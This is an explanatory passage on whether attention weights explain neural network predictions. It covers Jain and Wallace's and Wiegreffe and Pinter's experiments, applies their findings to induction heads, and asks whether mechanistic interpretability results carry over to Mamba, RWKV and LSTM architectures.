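Before induction heads were described, researchers often used attention weights to explain individual predictions. They coloured each word by its weight and took the most strongly coloured words as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks. An LSTM read each text in both directions, an attention layer took a weighted average of its hidden states, and a classifier predicted the answer from that average.

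If attention weights show which words mattered, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with a gradient-based measure, which estimates how much a small change to each word would affect the output. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37 with an LSTM and about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processed each word separately. On newsgroup posts, the same replacement raised the average from about 0.1 to about 0.65.

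Changing the attention weights often didn't change the prediction, although it should if the weights explain the prediction. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", led to practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace, who found this, suspected that the LSTM was the cause, because its hidden state at one word can contain information about all the others. A high weight on that state is therefore not necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

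Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one false. They first checked whether attention was useful by giving every position the same weight. On one of the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learned weights that barely improve accuracy are a poor test of whether weights can explain a network's predictions, so they dropped both news datasets.

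Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked to a considerable extent, which supports Jain and Wallace, although the weights differed less from the originals than weights chosen separately for each text. To test whether the original weights contained useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred them to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from four sources. Two of the tasks involve diagnoses in hospital records and two involve opinions in film reviews.

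| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's attention weights worked better than those the simple network learned, so they did identify useful words. The imitating network's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. They worked just as well on the anaemia task, but they had also stayed closer to the original weights on that task.

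Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the kind of explanation wanted. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one reflects how the network reached its output. Their results allow that attention weights can be plausible explanations, but give little reason to treat them as the only faithful account of a prediction.

Later work did not settle the dispute. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to rank input words by importance should use methods designed for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, examined tasks where attention weights agree with other measures of importance. In their experiments with people, using the weights as explanations still did not increase trust in and reliance on a model. The survey *Explainability for Large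 Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as likely to continue.

Although this evidence comes mostly from LSTMs, the problem that Jain and Wallace identified also exists in transformers, because after the first layer the vector at each position can contain information from other positions. For example, when an induction head processes the last A in A B C A, text coloured by its attention weights would highlight B but not the earlier A that caused the head to attend to B.

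The account of induction heads avoids this mistake because it doesn't rely on attention weights alone. Researchers found the role of the earlier A by analysing the matrices that produce the weights, and checked the head's effect by removing it. The Redwood Research experiment was also close to Jain and Wallace's test, since it replaced a head's attention weights and measured the result. Simplifying the weights removed part of the induction head's effect, so the weights mattered in that case.

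The objection is stronger for the heads that Olsson and colleagues found in their largest model. On repeated random text, the translation head put 85 percent of its attention on the expected tokens, compared with 75 percent for a head that copied literally. But its copying score was only 0.20, while the literal copier's was 0.89. Even when the translation head attended to the right foreign word, it did not always directly raise the probability of the matching prediction. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Until someone tests that guess, the attention pattern is good evidence of which tokens the head uses, but much weaker evidence that it translates them.

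### If model designs change

The Circuits passage expressed the hope that important models would stop changing, but they have not. Many developers now combine attention with recurrent layers, and an account of particular heads in one transformer could become irrelevant as designs change. Similarly, Lee and colleagues said they included older recurrent networks in their comparison to counterbalance a possible over-reliance on a few current methods.

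The more general a mechanistic account is, the more of it applies to other architectures. The location of an attention head in one model is unlikely to matter in the next. The finding that exact lookup requires a model to associate each item with what came before it has held up better. It helps explain why Mamba often needs its short convolution, and it may apply directly to the attention layers of hybrid models. Many of the tools used to study attention also worked on Mamba and RWKV.

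This reply is weaker for LSTMs. Bick and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso all extended circuit analysis to Mamba or similar models, whose linear updates can be rewritten in the form of attention. These models were sensible next cases because the existing tools worked on them, as they had on transformers. But they are also the recurrent networks most likely to resemble transformers, so they are a limited test of universality. An LSTM would be a harder test because it has nonlinear feedback at every step.
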